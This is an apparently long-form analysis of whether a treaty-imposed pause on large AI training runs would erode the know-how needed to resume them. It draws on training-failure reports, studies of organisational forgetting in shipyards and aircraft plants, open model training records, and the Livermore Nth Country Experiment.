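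MIRI's draft would allow roughly a thousand chips for a month, so engineers would still hunt for this sort of bug during a pause. Larger scale mostly makes the hunt more expensive, so an engineer needs a very good reason to rerun part of a 100,000-chip job to test a theory.

### Predicting the big run

The curve that engineers fit to their small trial runs often has the form

$$L(F) = L_\infty + aF^{-b}$$

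where $L$ is the model's error, $F$ is the number of FLOP used in training, and $L_\infty$ is the error that no amount of training would remove. Anyone with a modest cluster can estimate $a$ and $b$. Suppose an engineer gets $b$ wrong by 0.01. For a run ten times larger than the biggest trial, the forecast of the removable error would be off by about 2 per cent. For a run at 10^26 FLOP, when the law has allowed nothing above 10^24, it would be off by about 5 per cent. That sounds small, but developers use these curves to choose between designs that may differ by no more than that.

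Developers can practice the fitting on smaller runs, but they need a very large run to find out whether the fit was good. Even at Meta, Salpekar and colleagues had to extrapolate from experiments on 256 chips to estimate whether their new recovery method would harm the finished model.

### Reinforcement learning on many machines

Reinforcement learning needs different coordination, because separate sets of machines run the model's attempts at tasks, grade them and update the weights. One attempt may take seconds and another hours. The chips that update the weights can wait for the slowest attempt or use attempts from an out-of-date version of the model, which can make training unstable. A team that runs 100 attempts at a time will rarely see a fault that hangs one in 10,000, while a team that runs 100,000 will see it about ten times in every round.

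Many of the other difficulties also occur on small clusters. Zhou and colleagues, whose debugging tool ByteDance also uses on the training stages after pre-training, found two software frameworks that counted different parts of a text towards the error, a mismatch that can occur on a single server. Companies also run many copies of a model at once every day to serve their customers, and they could keep doing so during a pause. Reinforcement learning probably depends less than pre-training on skills that can only be practised at scale, although the largest jobs, with long tasks and tens of thousands of chips, would still be hard to rehearse.

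### What OpenAI said about GPT-4.5

In 2025 OpenAI published a conversation about training GPT-4.5, a much larger model than GPT-4. Sam Altman, the chief executive, questioned three people who had worked on it, including Amin Tootoonchian, the company's chief system architect. Most of what follows is in Deciphr AI's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a set of automated notes with quotations.

The project began about two years before the conversation, when the company knew that a large new cluster was coming. The aim was a model ten times smarter than GPT-4, though it is unclear exactly what that means. The team spent about a year preparing for the run and did some very large trial runs in that time. They still started with many known problems unsolved, because fixing them all first would have delayed the run too long.

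The engineers could not reuse GPT-4's training software unchanged. No single cluster had enough chips, so they had to spread the run over several and change how they tracked its state. Failures were frequent at first, partly because the hardware was new. In Timewell's retelling, Tootoonchian said that a company operating at this scale sees kinds of failure that the manufacturers have never seen. At one point the team's status page showed an estimate of two years for the run. The estimate came down as the engineers fixed problems during the run, and the failure rate fell as they got to know the machines.

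One bug in an OpenAI training run took a long time to find. The run kept crashing, perhaps once in every hundred or every thousand steps, which is rare enough that a less persistent team might have just restarted it each time. There were also several other unsolved problems with different symptoms. The engineers voted on the most likely cause, and the right answer got the fewest votes. It was an error in a simple summation function in PyTorch, the public software library that much of the field relies on. OpenAI had written its own code for most operations and used PyTorch's version only in unusual cases, and the error was in a code path that most users never reach. When someone fixed the line, all the other problems went away too.

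On a small run this bug would probably have looked like bad luck, if it had appeared at all. The people who voted were some of the most experienced in the world at this work, and collectively they guessed wrong. The team found the bug because someone read through the code and because they refused to tolerate unexplained crashes. A new team could adopt that refusal as a rule, but it would have to believe in the rule even when every day of delay was costing a great deal of money.

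Monitoring the run took judgment that was harder to teach. One participant compared it to reading tea leaves. When asked how often something looked very bad and then turned out to be fine, a participant said about half the time, and thought a lower figure would mean they weren't looking closely enough. The team was also surprised to find that different parts of their work scaled differently.

The participants thought that a handful of people could now retrain a GPT-4-class model, whereas GPT-4.5 had taken hundreds of people and nearly all of the company's effort. They attributed the difference to having better systems now and having been through it before. If they are right, most of the labour at a new scale goes into problems that somebody has to solve only once, and a state that wanted to get back to an old scale after a pause would need to keep only a few good people.

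But the team that made this estimate had just finished the larger run, and still had working software and the colleagues who wrote it close by. The estimate shows how much easier a task gets for people who have since done something harder. It doesn't show how well the same few people would manage after eight years away. It also doesn't apply to the next step up in scale. Tootoonchian said that GPT-4.5 was at the edge of what their old systems could keep running, and that another tenfold increase would require much better fault tolerance.

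### How much of this does software now do?

Engineers have turned much of this skill into code, which weakens the premise. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) reports that they at first had to restart interrupted runs by hand because the standard software could not recover automatically. Some smaller projects continued to do this. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that the developers of Salamandra, a family of open models, still resubmitted each failed job themselves, though a standard scheduler could do much of this for them.

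Wan and colleagues report that ByteDance kept 9,600 chips doing useful work for up to 97 per cent of a three-month run. Of the incidents that ByteDance's recovery software, ByteRobust, resolved in that run, 73 per cent ended when it removed a suspect machine and restarted the job. In a second run the share was 57 per cent. When a run hangs without an error message, the software compares what all the machines are doing and removes the group that looks different. That group usually includes several healthy machines, but an idle cluster costs more than a few spares. If a restart fails, the software tries undoing the latest code change. At Meta, a tool for finding the machine that is holding up a job picked the right server in 97.8 per cent of about 1,500 deliberate failures, though those tests ran on hundreds of chips, not tens of thousands.

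Engineers have automated some of the harder diagnosis as well. OpGuard, the ByteDance debugging tool, compares a suspect run with a trusted one, operation by operation, and finds the first place where the numbers differ by even a single bit. Zhou and colleagues say it cut diagnosis from days to minutes in about twenty production cases. But the tool needs a comparable run that gives the right answers, which may be hard to find when a team is trying something new.

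All of these reports come from people describing their own tools, and companies are more likely to publish their successes, but the reports also describe openly the work that people still had to do. Numerical faults still took Meta's engineers up to several days to deal with. At ByteDance, a run that produced meaningless values took more than an hour to fix on average, compared with a minute and a half for an ordinary chip error, and Nvidia's diagnostic program caught only about 70 per cent of silent corruption. People also decided when to change the code or the data during a run. Such changes made up 11 per cent of the resolved incidents in one of ByteDance's two runs and 25 per cent in the other. When the engineers introduced long-context training, which teaches a model to handle very long texts, it caused several failures that no test had caught.

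Some fault-hunting also happens outside training. *Core dump epidemiology* (Bronson, 2026) recounts how OpenAI engineers found an 18-year-old bug by studying crashes across a whole population of machines in the systems that fetch data for models already in use. Network specialists also work on faults. In the 2025 conversation, Tootoonchian wished for a network that would work around its own faults without involving him. In a later episode of the OpenAI Podcast, *Why AI needs a new kind of supercomputer network*, two OpenAI engineers described a design intended to keep users from having to worry about such faults.

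The premise is therefore only partly true. Software now does most of the routine work at scales that companies have already reached, and a state that kept the software would not need people who remember how to do that work by hand. But the software would not give it the ability to train at larger scales. Meta's restart method worked well at 32,000 chips but wasted more than half the machine's time at 100,000, and someone had to work out why and design a replacement.

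Even at a familiar scale, the tools suit the hardware engineers built them for. Wan and colleagues found that diagnostic programs lag behind each new generation of chips, so their own blunter methods mattered most in the first months of a new cluster. A state that broke out of the pause using the same chips it had run throughout would avoid much of this trouble. If it had to assemble newer chips into a larger cluster, it would face the same early problems again, with whatever engineers it still had.

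## How fast people and organisations forget unused skills

The decay argument also assumes that skills fade when nobody practises them. The effect on breakout depends on how quickly they fade. Economists have tried to measure this since 1990, mostly using records from shipyards and aircraft plants. Their estimates of how much know-how survives an idle year range from about 3 per cent to all of it.

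### The retention-rate model

In 1936 T. P. Wright reported that the labour needed to build an aeroplane fell steadily as a factory built more of them. Engineers came to expect a fall of about 20 per cent with every doubling of total output. This simple learning curve measures experience by the factory's total output to date, so an aeroplane built thirty years ago counts as much as one built last month.

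Linda Argote, Sara Beckman and Dennis Epple changed that in 1990 by letting experience wear away. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, later used the same rule for airliners:

$$E_t = \lambda E_{t-1} + q_{t-1}$$

Here $E_t$ is the organisation's experience in month $t$, $q_{t-1}$ is the number of units it finished the month before, and $\lambda$ is the monthly retention rate. The labour needed for one unit is

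$$L = A E^{-b}$$

where $A$ and $b$ are constants that the economist estimates from the data. If $\lambda$ is 1, nothing is ever forgotten and the model is the old learning curve again.

When production stops, $q$ is zero and the share of experience left after $n$ months is $\lambda^n$. A monthly retention rate of 0.96 leaves 61 per cent after a year, while 0.75 leaves 3 per cent. Because the losses compound, small differences in the rate have large effects over a long pause. After eight years, a rate of 0.99 would leave 38 per cent and a rate of 0.96 only 2 per cent.

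The equation also gives a relearning time, which is how long a restarted team needs to recover what it lost. A factory with steady output eventually reaches a level of experience at which each month's production just replaces what it forgets, and that level is

$$E^* = \frac{q}{1-\lambda}$$

At a rate of 0.96, $E^*$ is 25 months' worth of output. If the factory stops for a year, it loses 39 per cent of its experience. When it restarts at the old pace, the gap between $E$ and $E^*$ shrinks by 4 per cent a month, so the factory needs 17 months to make up half the loss. A factory with a rate of 0.75 would lose nearly all its experience in the same year but make up half the loss in less than three months, because it never had more than four months' worth of output to recover.

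The model has no floor. Given enough time, experience falls to nothing, however good the drawings in the filing cabinet are.

### Liberty ships

Argote, Beckman and Epple estimated the retention rate from production of Liberty ships, the standard cargo vessels that American yards built in great numbers during the Second World War. Liberty ships suited the study because many yards built nearly the same ship and their output varied from month to month. If a yard's recent output predicts its efficiency better than its total output to date does, the yard has presumably forgotten some of what it learned earlier.

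According to *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*, a blog post on this research, the researchers concluded that the yards lost 15 to 25 per cent of their knowledge every month. Benkard likewise gives a monthly retention rate of 0.75 to 0.85 for the two earlier studies he knew of, one on these ships and one on service franchises. He says this would leave 5 to 15 per cent of experience after a year, but compounding those rates over twelve months gives 3 to 14 per cent.

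The economist Peter Thompson then went back to the wartime records in the National Archives for *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?* (2001). He added data on the yards' investment in plant and equipment, which changed the estimates of how much they had learned, because a yard that buys better cranes needs fewer hours per ship even if its workers have learned nothing. Data on ship quality in the archives also suggested that the yards had become more productive partly by building worse ships.

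Thompson's *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?* (2007) found that rates of forgetting were far below the earlier figures and "may well be zero". New data let him control for changes in what each yard was building. A yard that switches from a plain ship to a harder variant needs more hours, and those extra hours look like forgetting in a model that treats all ships as identical.

*The Organisational Forgetting Curve* gives Thompson's revised rate as 3 to 6 per cent a month and says an idle yard would lose half its knowledge in about a year. That is right only at the top of the range, since a yard losing 3 per cent a month would still have 69 per cent of its knowledge after a year. The blog's range is compatible with Thompson's "may well be zero" if his estimates were too imprecise to rule out zero, as his wording suggests.

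### Lockheed's airliner

Benkard's study is the most detailed of these. Lockheed gave him figures for the labour that went into each L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. It built 250 of them between 1970 and 1984, and he used the first 238 because the data for the last twelve were incomplete. Demand for air travel was erratic in those years, and Lockheed's output swung between 4 and 42 aircraft a year. These swings make forgetting easier to detect. Benkard notes that when production is steady, a factory that learns at 20 per cent and forgets nothing can produce the same data as one that learns at 25 per cent and forgets 5 per cent.

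Labour hours on Lockheed's L-1011 followed an ordinary learning curve for the first 112 aircraft. Number 112 took 226,000 hours of direct labour, about a sixth of what the first took. The hours then rose again and were still at a peak when Lockheed finished number 181 in March 1980.

The simple learning curve cannot explain a rise in the labour needed per aircraft. Once Benkard allowed experience to decay, the variation that his model left unexplained fell by about three quarters. His two main estimates of the monthly retention rate were 0.952 and 0.960. The higher one also allows for a new, shorter version of the aircraft that Lockheed began building in 1978. Only about 70 per cent of the experience with one version carried over to the other, so the first aircraft of the new type needed about 25 per cent more labour than one of the old type would have.

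The table shows what each of these rates would leave of an organisation's experience if it produced nothing at all.

| Monthly retention rate | Estimate | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | Early studies, low end | 3% | 0.1% | almost nothing |
| 0.85 | Early studies, high end | 14% | 2% | almost nothing |
| 0.94 | Liberty ships revised, low end | 48% | 23% | 0.3% |
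| 0.96 | L-1011 | 61% | 38% | 2% |
| 0.97 | Liberty ships revised, high end | 69% | 48% | 5% |
| 1.00 | Liberty ships revised, if forgetting was zero | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The last column extrapolates far beyond what these studies observed. Lockheed never had an eight-year break in production, and nobody knows whether the rate of forgetting would have stayed constant over one. Experience might fade quickly at first, as the least practised workers leave, and then more slowly.

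Efficiency also falls by less than experience does. Benkard put the exponent $b$ at 0.63, so a year's idleness, which removes 39 per cent of Lockheed's experience, would raise the labour needed for the next aircraft by about 36 per cent. After eight idle years, Lockheed would have at most two or three aircraft's worth of experience left and would be roughly back where it started.

### Did Lockheed really forget?

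Benkard considered several other reasons for the rise in hours. Hours per aircraft peaked when output was high, which counts against the explanation that Lockheed kept idle workers on the payroll when orders were scarce. In that case, hours should have peaked when output was lowest. There was also a strike in late 1977, but Lockheed was already building very few aircraft at the time.

One rival explanation was that building two versions at once raised the labour needed for both. A learning curve with one extra term, switched on when the new version arrived, fit the data almost as well as the model with forgetting. Benkard rejected this explanation because of the timing. Labour hours had started to rise before the new version appeared, and for about two years afterwards that version took more and more labour, although the mix had not changed. The argument is reasonable, but it rests on a few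 years of one factory's history.

Morris Kleiner, Jerry Nickelsburg and Adam Pilarski were not convinced by the forgetting explanation. Nickelsburg and Pilarski had been economists at McDonnell Douglas, another aircraft maker, in the 1980s, and they knew what could go wrong on an assembly line. *Is forgetting a problem?* (Clement, 2011) describes how the three added parts shortages and strikes to the model for the L-1011 and for McDonnell Douglas's own MD-80. They also counted aircraft that airlines had grounded for maintenance, because an airline with a grounded aircraft may demand parts from one that is still on the line. Their model then followed the MD-80's costs closely without having to assume any forgetting. For the L-1011 they had to use a substitute for missing data on parts shortages, but the estimated effect of forgetting shrank there too.

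They also studied strikes, when managers take production workers' places on the line. Costs rose slightly just before and after a strike, then soon returned to normal. According to Clement, they concluded that individual workers had forgotten a little and the organisation hardly anything.

The strikes are better evidence against the early ship estimates than against Benkard's. Lockheed's strike lasted three months. On Benkard's learning curve, a complete stop of that length would raise the labour needed per aircraft by only about 8 per cent at his retention rate of 0.96, which might well look slight on a graph. At the ship estimate of 0.75, the rise would be more than 70 per cent, which would have been obvious. The quick return to normal does count against Benkard, since his model predicts a slow one, but strikers return to their old jobs and laid-off workers often do not.

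All of these studies infer knowledge from costs, but costs also depend on other things. Thompson (2012), in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, points out that Wright was careful not to call his 1936 result a learning curve. An unmeasured parts shortage or an unrecorded change of product looks like forgetting, which probably explains why the estimates have come down as the data have improved. Real differences between workplaces must also account for some of the spread in estimates, because an organisation that replaces half its staff in a year will lose more knowledge than one that keeps them.

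### Losing people and losing skill

Benkard remarks that "forgetting" may be the wrong word, because an organisation can lose experience without any individual forgetting anything. Lockheed laid people off when orders fell, and when orders recovered it often could not get the same people back and had to train new ones. Even the workers who stayed were often new to their jobs, because the machinists' union contract gave senior workers first claim on better jobs, and a single vacancy could lead to as many as ten people changing jobs.

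His data could not separate the departure of workers from the fading of their skills. *On The Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (Brachet and David, 2011) separated the two using records of ambulance companies and their staff. It found that the companies did forget, and that a sizable part of the loss came from skill decay among people who were still there. This is the best evidence that a developer would lose know-how during a pause even if nobody resigned.

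Psychologists have studied more directly how individuals lose skills. In 1998 Winfred Arthur and three colleagues pooled the results of 53 articles on people who had learned a skill and then stopped using it. After more than a year, performance had dropped by about 1.4 standard deviations, which would put a formerly average performer in the bottom tenth of the original group. Performance fell more on cognitive tasks than on physical ones, and more on tasks that demanded accuracy than on those that demanded speed.

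This is bad news for AI training engineers, whose work is nearly all cognitive. But many participants in these studies have only just learned the task, and someone who has done a job for ten years is likely to retain the skills better than someone who took a short course. Studies of working professionals are therefore more useful here, although there are fewer of them.

In a 2014 study, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots relied on automation in their daily work and said they seldom practised flying by hand, yet they could still handle the controls mostly well. They had more trouble with the mental tasks of manual flying, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display or noticing that an instrument had failed. This is worrying because engineers do similar mental work when the error curve wobbles during a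 training run and the recovery software detects no fault.

Doctors seem to have lost a similar skill within months. In 2025 Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues reported on four Polish centres where doctors had begun to use AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In colonoscopies done without the AI, doctors found at least one growth 28.4 per cent of the time before it was introduced and 22.4 per cent afterwards. The study was not a randomised trial, so something else may have caused the drop. If the AI did cause it, people can lose part of a skill while still doing the job every day, because a machine now does the part that gave them practice.

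There is less evidence on programmers. In 2018, Jacob Krüger and colleagues surveyed 60 open-source developers about code they had worked on and compared their answers with records of who had changed what and when. The developers' familiarity with the code faded over time, but the standard forgetting curve fitted only partly. Programmers who forget how a file works can also reread it, whereas a welder can't regain the feel for a joint by reading.

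### Relearning

Hermann Ebbinghaus, the German psychologist who began the experimental study of memory, measured forgetting by how long it took to reverse. In the 1880s he memorised lists of nonsense syllables, put them aside and later timed himself as he learned them again. If $T_1$ is the time the first learning took and $T_2$ the time the second took, the saving is

$$S = \frac{T_1 - T_2}{T_1}$$

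After a month, relearning still took about a fifth less time than the original learning. Later researchers have found similar savings in many kinds of skill, so someone who does badly on the first day back may recover fast. Measurements of decay usually record that first day, so they can make a loss look more serious than it will be a few weeks later.

The retention-rate model leaves out the fact that people can relearn a skill faster than they first learned it. In the equation, a factory that has fallen from 100 aircraft's worth of experience to 20 regains it as slowly as it first gained it. That may be about right if the restarted factory is full of new workers, but it is too pessimistic if the old ones come back.

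After a training pause, who returns may therefore matter more than the retention rate. A team of former frontier engineers would perhaps be rusty for some weeks and then improve quickly. Newcomers with the same files would have no earlier learning to speed them up, though they could still learn faster than the pioneers did if the files were good.

### From aircraft to training runs

Nobody can estimate a retention rate for frontier training as Benkard did for Lockheed. He had data on 238 nearly identical aircraft, while a developer has only a few very large runs that differ in scale and software, with no agreed unit of output. A forecast of breakout time that used Benkard's estimate of 0.96 would therefore be applying a rate based on workers who repeated the same assemblies for years.

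These studies also measured efficiency, not ability. The first L-1011 took six times as much labour as the best one, but Lockheed built it with a workforce that had never built one before. A state in a hurry to train a prohibited model might accept paying for six times the labour. Months of failed runs on an expensive cluster would be a more serious problem, and labour hours per aircraft are a poor guide to whether inexperience would cause them.

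Training a model also involves a different kind of learning from building aircraft or ships. Benkard distinguishes industries such as these, where workers get better by repeating a task, from chemicals and semiconductors, where engineers keep making small improvements to the process itself. The only industries in which he knew of documented forgetting were aircraft, ships and service franchises, which all depended on the skill of individual workers and had fairly high turnover. Training a model is more like running a chemical plant, because much of what engineers learn goes into the code. Benkard suspected that forgetting would not matter in every industry. If he was right, rates from shipyards and aircraft plants probably overstate how much AI know-how would be lost overall. They are a much poorer guide to the loss of judgment that never reached the code.

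The effect of Lockheed's change of aircraft model may apply better to AI training. If a shorter fuselage and a different cargo hold made 30 per cent of the old experience useless, a new generation of chips or a tenfold larger cluster could easily do the same to a training team's experience, in addition to any decay.

How much know-how an organisation retains also depends partly on its own choices. Benkard suggests that a company could avoid layoffs even when it has too little work, or arrange to get its former workers back later. Lockheed had little reason to pay for either, because it was losing money on every L-1011 it built. A government that regarded frontier training as a strategic capability would have a much stronger reason to do so.

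Developers have kept improving despite gaps between their largest runs. Suppose a company completes one such run a year and keeps 96% of its experience each month. In the model, its experience would never exceed about 2.6 runs, and would fall to 1.6 before each new one. But developers keep training models between these runs. OpenAI, for example, did very large trial runs for GPT-4.5. The MIRI draft would forbid trials of that size, so past gaps are a poor guide to what would happen during the pause it would impose.

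## What published recipes, logs and code preserve

The retention-rate model leaves out whatever an organisation has on file. The fourth premise of the decay argument is that these files cannot replace what people forget. This is unusually easy to test in AI, because since 2022 several developers have published their code, data and working notes along with their models, and other developers have tried to build on this material.

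A frontier company's private files are much fuller than anything it publishes, and a state that broke the pause with the company's help would have access to both. If public records alone can take a team most of the way to a frontier model, the premise that know-how would be lost during a pause is weak. Even if public records aren't enough, the private files might be.

### What each kind of record holds

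| Record | What a later team gets from it | What it usually leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Technical report | The design, the main settings and the test scores | Failed attempts, and the reasons for many choices |
| Training code | The exact procedure, including fixes for known faults | Why the engineers wrote it that way |
| Training data | The texts and the proportions of the mixture | The experiments behind those proportions |
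| Intermediate checkpoints | The model at many stages, to restart from or compare with | What the engineers noticed at each stage |
| Day-by-day log | What went wrong, in order, and what people tried | Whatever nobody thought worth noting |
| Post-mortem | The cause and the cure | How uncertain people were at the time |

Few developers publish all of this. Open-weight developers, such as the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Moonshot, release the finished weights and a technical report but not the training data. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) without having to go back to an earlier checkpoint, according to *Foundation Model Engineering*, an online guide. Moonshot's 2025 report on Kimi K2 explains how the company kept a model with a trillion weights stable during an even longer training run. A reader can copy these methods but has to find the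 data elsewhere.

Fully open developers release nearly everything. Ai2, an American nonprofit, published OLMo 3 in late 2025 with all its training data, code, intermediate checkpoints and logs (Interconnects, *Olmo 3*). Wolfe, in *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, says anyone could retrain the models from scratch with this material. Ai2 did the same for the 3.1 update, and Data Phoenix notes that researchers can use a tool called OlmoTrace to trace a model's behaviour to particular training texts. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) released a separate checkpoint for each stage after pre-training, so others can see what each stage changed.

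The first long public training logs are from 2022. Meta's engineers published their logbook from training OPT-175B, and the BigScience collaboration kept a similar chronicle for BLOOM, which it trained on a French public supercomputer. Both are largely about hardware failures and restarts. When the training error jumped, engineers typically went back to an earlier checkpoint, skipped the data that seemed to have caused the problem and restarted. According to *Foundation Model Engineering*, this wasted millions of dollars' worth of chip time. The logs are now mainly of historical interest, because later designs prevent many of the faults they describe.

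### A failure from symptom to cure

Not everyone benefited from those better designs at once. David Hall and Percy Liang started Marin in 2024 to train models entirely in public, and the project now belongs to the nonprofit Open Athena. In 2025 it trained a model with 32 billion weights. On most days one person kept the run going, according to Google Open Source Blog's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). Marin later published a retrospective that is among the most candid accounts of a failure in large-scale training.

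The first symptom was a series of loss spikes, or sudden jumps in the model's error, many more than the team had seen when it trained a smaller model with the same recipe. The error came back down each time. Outsiders following the run disagreed about what the spikes meant, and some said the run was doomed. The engineers noticed that spikes tended to follow unusually large gradients (the raw adjustments computed from each batch of data), so after about 56,000 steps they capped gradients at a fifth of the old limit. When that didn't work, they limited any change to the weights that was far above the recent average. On a tip from Luca Soldaini, who worked on OLMo, they also tried skipping such changes. The spikes became milder but kept coming, and one of the limits was accidentally off for several thousand steps.

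After 80,000 steps, the spikes became too severe for any of these measures to control. The team rebuilt the running statistics that the training software uses, which helped for a few thousand steps. They then replaced the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes to the weights. This helped for a little longer before the model began getting steadily worse. Because neither change had a lasting effect, they concluded that the weakness was in the model's design.

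The team traced the spikes to attention, the part of the model that decides which earlier words matter to the next one. Attention multiplies two lists of numbers, called queries and keys, and if these numbers grow too large, a small change in either list can change the result sharply. QK-norm rescales both lists before multiplying them. The team moved the old weights into a design with QK-norm and resumed training. The error rose at first but recovered within about 10 billion tokens, or roughly 300 steps, and the spikes disappeared.

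Researchers at Ai2 and Google DeepMind had already published the fix. They had reported that QK-norm made large models more stable, and Marin's team had considered using it. The team left it out because their 8-billion-weight model and a trial with 70 billion had both been stable without it, a decision they later blamed partly on "some hubris". The published evidence was also mixed, since Meta seemed to have trained much larger Llama models without QK-norm. The team could not tell from published work that this run would need it.

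*Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (Dial, 2026) reports that Marin's newest model uses a form of QK-norm and that the two large runs before it finished without a loss spike. So the team retained the lesson, though it still employed people who had learned it the hard way.

Someone with only Marin's code would have missed another of its mistakes. Late in the 32-billion-weight run, the model scored about 22 points below its weakest rival on a standard test of school mathematics. Questions from the test had got into the training data in an unusual format, which made the model worse at answering them in the normal one. The engineers had changed their code to drop the file containing those questions, but the cluster was still using a copy it had stored earlier.

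### What is usually missing

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) begins with a warning that published reports show only what worked. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, wrote the playbook after training SmolLM3, which has 3 billion weights. Experiments and debugging took more than 160,000 chip-hours, over half as much as the final run, according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, a summary of the playbook. One bug became apparent only after a trillion tokens, when the model was weaker than it should have been, and the engineers had to restart the run. *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) explains that they had split each layer among several chips and given every chip the same random starting numbers, when each needed its own.

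A team that cannot read about failed experiments will repeat some of them. Marin's public *Selected Experiment Reports* partly addresses this problem. It includes three tests of adding cleaner copies of Wikipedia, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site late in training, none of which brought a major improvement. But many entries have no stated conclusion.

Even a successful training run can leave a poor record if the team was in a hurry. Arcee AI, an American start-up, trained a 400-billion-weight model on 2,048 chips in 33 days, for about $20 million. It used a mixture-of-experts design, in which only a few of the model's many sub-networks process each token. In the early runs, some sub-networks stopped receiving tokens and the model stopped improving. Arcee's engineers blamed the existing method of distributing tokens and devised a new one. But they introduced five other stabilising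 measures along with it because they were short of time, as The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* reports. The run then went smoothly, but a later team cannot tell from it which of the six changes it needs.

A recorded setting may also be closer to failure than it looks. Dial describes a small Marin trial in which the largest spike in one part of the model's gradients was about 6 times the typical size. When one learning rate was set 20 per cent higher, the largest spike was about 60 times the typical size, and at 40 per cent higher it was about 700 times. Someone reading a document that listed only the original setting would not learn how sharply the spikes grow.

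The biggest gaps are in reinforcement learning. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) says that very little good data for it is public and that the open software is immature compared with what frontier companies use. Other new developers have bought private datasets and hired large engineering teams to get round this. Marin has kept a much better record of its own work. Its engineers tracked over 100 versions of a model called Snowball, recording the data, code and design decisions for each. The released version descends from 14 interconnected models, most of which had got worse on at least some tests.

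Records also seldom show who did what. Hall (2026) complains in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* that credit for models goes to organisations or enormous lists of authors, and names the people responsible for each part of Marin's latest run. Such a list could be more useful than another technical report to a government trying to reassemble a team after ten years.

People do write down some rules of thumb, especially when they have to teach them. In its course slides on pre-training, Argonne National Laboratory (2026) describes the ways to split a model among chips and advises adding them in order of how much trouble they cause.

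### Rebuilding models from the record

Developers who can download a model have little reason to reproduce it exactly. The practical test of the published record is whether they can use it to build an equally good model.

Marin's first target was Llama 3.1 8B, which Meta had released without its training data. Hall reports that Marin's model matched or beat it on 16 of 19 tests. For its 32-billion-weight model, the team copied the dimensions of Ai2's OLMo 2 32B, which has a full public record, and beat that model on 14 of 19 tests. Marin's model did less well against Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B. The gap was widest in mathematics, and Alibaba has not published Qwen's detailed data mixture.

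The later stages of training can also be reproduced on a small scale. Pluralis' *From Base to Reasoning Model* reports that one researcher did this within weeks on a single server, using a recipe based mainly on SmolLM3's.

Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) calls Marin's training run the largest open, live run in history. The model is a mixture of experts with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are active for any one token. It finished pre-training on 5 November 2026, nearly four weeks ahead of schedule, after 18 trillion tokens on 768 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. Training takes about six operations per active weight per token, so the run used about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, two and a half times what MIRI's draft treaty would allow.

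Marin had only ten full-time staff by then, which makes the GPT-4.5 team's estimate that a handful of people could retrain GPT-4 more believable. One of the ten had joined only weeks before the launch but contributed to both the data and the low-level code. Hall missed the preparations because of a holiday and then an illness, and the others managed without him. He writes that the run has been almost boring and that the software recovers from hardware failures by itself.

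But these projects cannot show what people could do with documents alone, because their engineers were already working in the field and talked to people at other laboratories. Marin's engineers, for example, took a tip from Soldaini. In Collins's laser study, only groups with that kind of contact succeeded. A cleaner test would give the literature to capable newcomers and forbid them to talk to anyone who had done the work. The Nth Country Experiment at Livermore came close to this.

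### The Nth Country Experiment

After France became the fourth nuclear power in 1960, American analysts began to worry about the "Nth country", the next one to build a bomb. In the spring of 1964, Livermore asked two young physicists who knew nothing about weapons, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a bomb that would give a small country some influence over its neighbours. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The fullest account comes from the National Security Archive (2025), an American group that publishes declassified documents.

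The physicists could use only unclassified literature, computers and ordinary technical support. They could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because a surprised look might have told them they were on the right track. To test an idea, they described the experiment in writing, and anonymous weapons designers calculated the result and sent it back, according to Nautilus.

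Livermore had expected the work to take a year. The physicists had a complete design by the end of 1965 and a final one a year later, after about three person-years of effort. They chose the harder of the two basic types of bomb, partly because it was more interesting. Two Livermore reviewers, Eby and Germain, pointed out that a real government might have cared more about quick results.

Dobson recalled decades later that James Frank, a senior Livermore designer, had told them their design would have made "a pretty impressive bang", on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima. Wellerstein (2012), in *Re-examining The Nth Country Experiment (1967)*, was not persuaded that it would have worked. Censors had removed nearly everything that could settle the matter, and what remained of Eby and Germain's review was discouraging. Livermore's calculations disagreed with two of the physicists' figures,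 and the reviewers thought the physicists' confidence in the size of the explosion was unwarranted. Wellerstein concluded that there was no evidence of either success or clear failure.

Documents that the National Security Archive published in 2025 slightly strengthen the case that the experiment succeeded. Frank called it a success in briefings soon afterward, and a State Department notice from the time described the design as workable. These records are stronger evidence than a memory from decades later, but they contain only the conclusion, without the calculations behind it.

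The physicists built nothing, so the experiment did not test the work of making the parts. Their report assumed a reactor and processing plants costing about $60 million, with several hundred staff. When asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, and noted that these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. They also had more than a library to rely on, because the people who answered their proposed tests had access to secret programs and data from real explosions.

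AI engineers with good documents would be better placed, because their recipe would already be code and they could run small experiments instead of asking an expert. They would still have to use those experiments to predict the result of a full-size training run.

### Whether recipes go out of date

Recipes, like skills, can become obsolete when chips and software change. Marin faced a version of this problem when it had to move all its software from Google's TPU chips, which it had used to train its earlier models, to Nvidia's chips for the 535-billion-weight run. The schedule allowed about 25 days to get everything working and prepare the run.

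Dial was most worried about problems that nobody on the team knew to look for, so in the month before the launch the engineers used the new chips as heavily as they could and looked through large numbers of charts by hand. One fault, which no older document could have described, appeared only on the Nvidia chips, about once in 10,000 steps and in one run out of ten. When it occurred, a calculation that the software had split among several chips came out wrong and damaged the model's output layer.

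Still, most of the recipe survived the move, which delayed a team in good practice by only weeks. Other developers have published full recipes for other makers' chips. *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) comes with the code, data mixtures and checkpoints for a model trained entirely on AMD's chips.

Marin's engineers designed their latest model mainly to get as much useful work as they could from the particular chips they had. A later team with different chips should probably make some design choices differently, and Dial's account of the reasons would help it see which. A state that still had its old chips and the matching software could run the old recipe with few changes.

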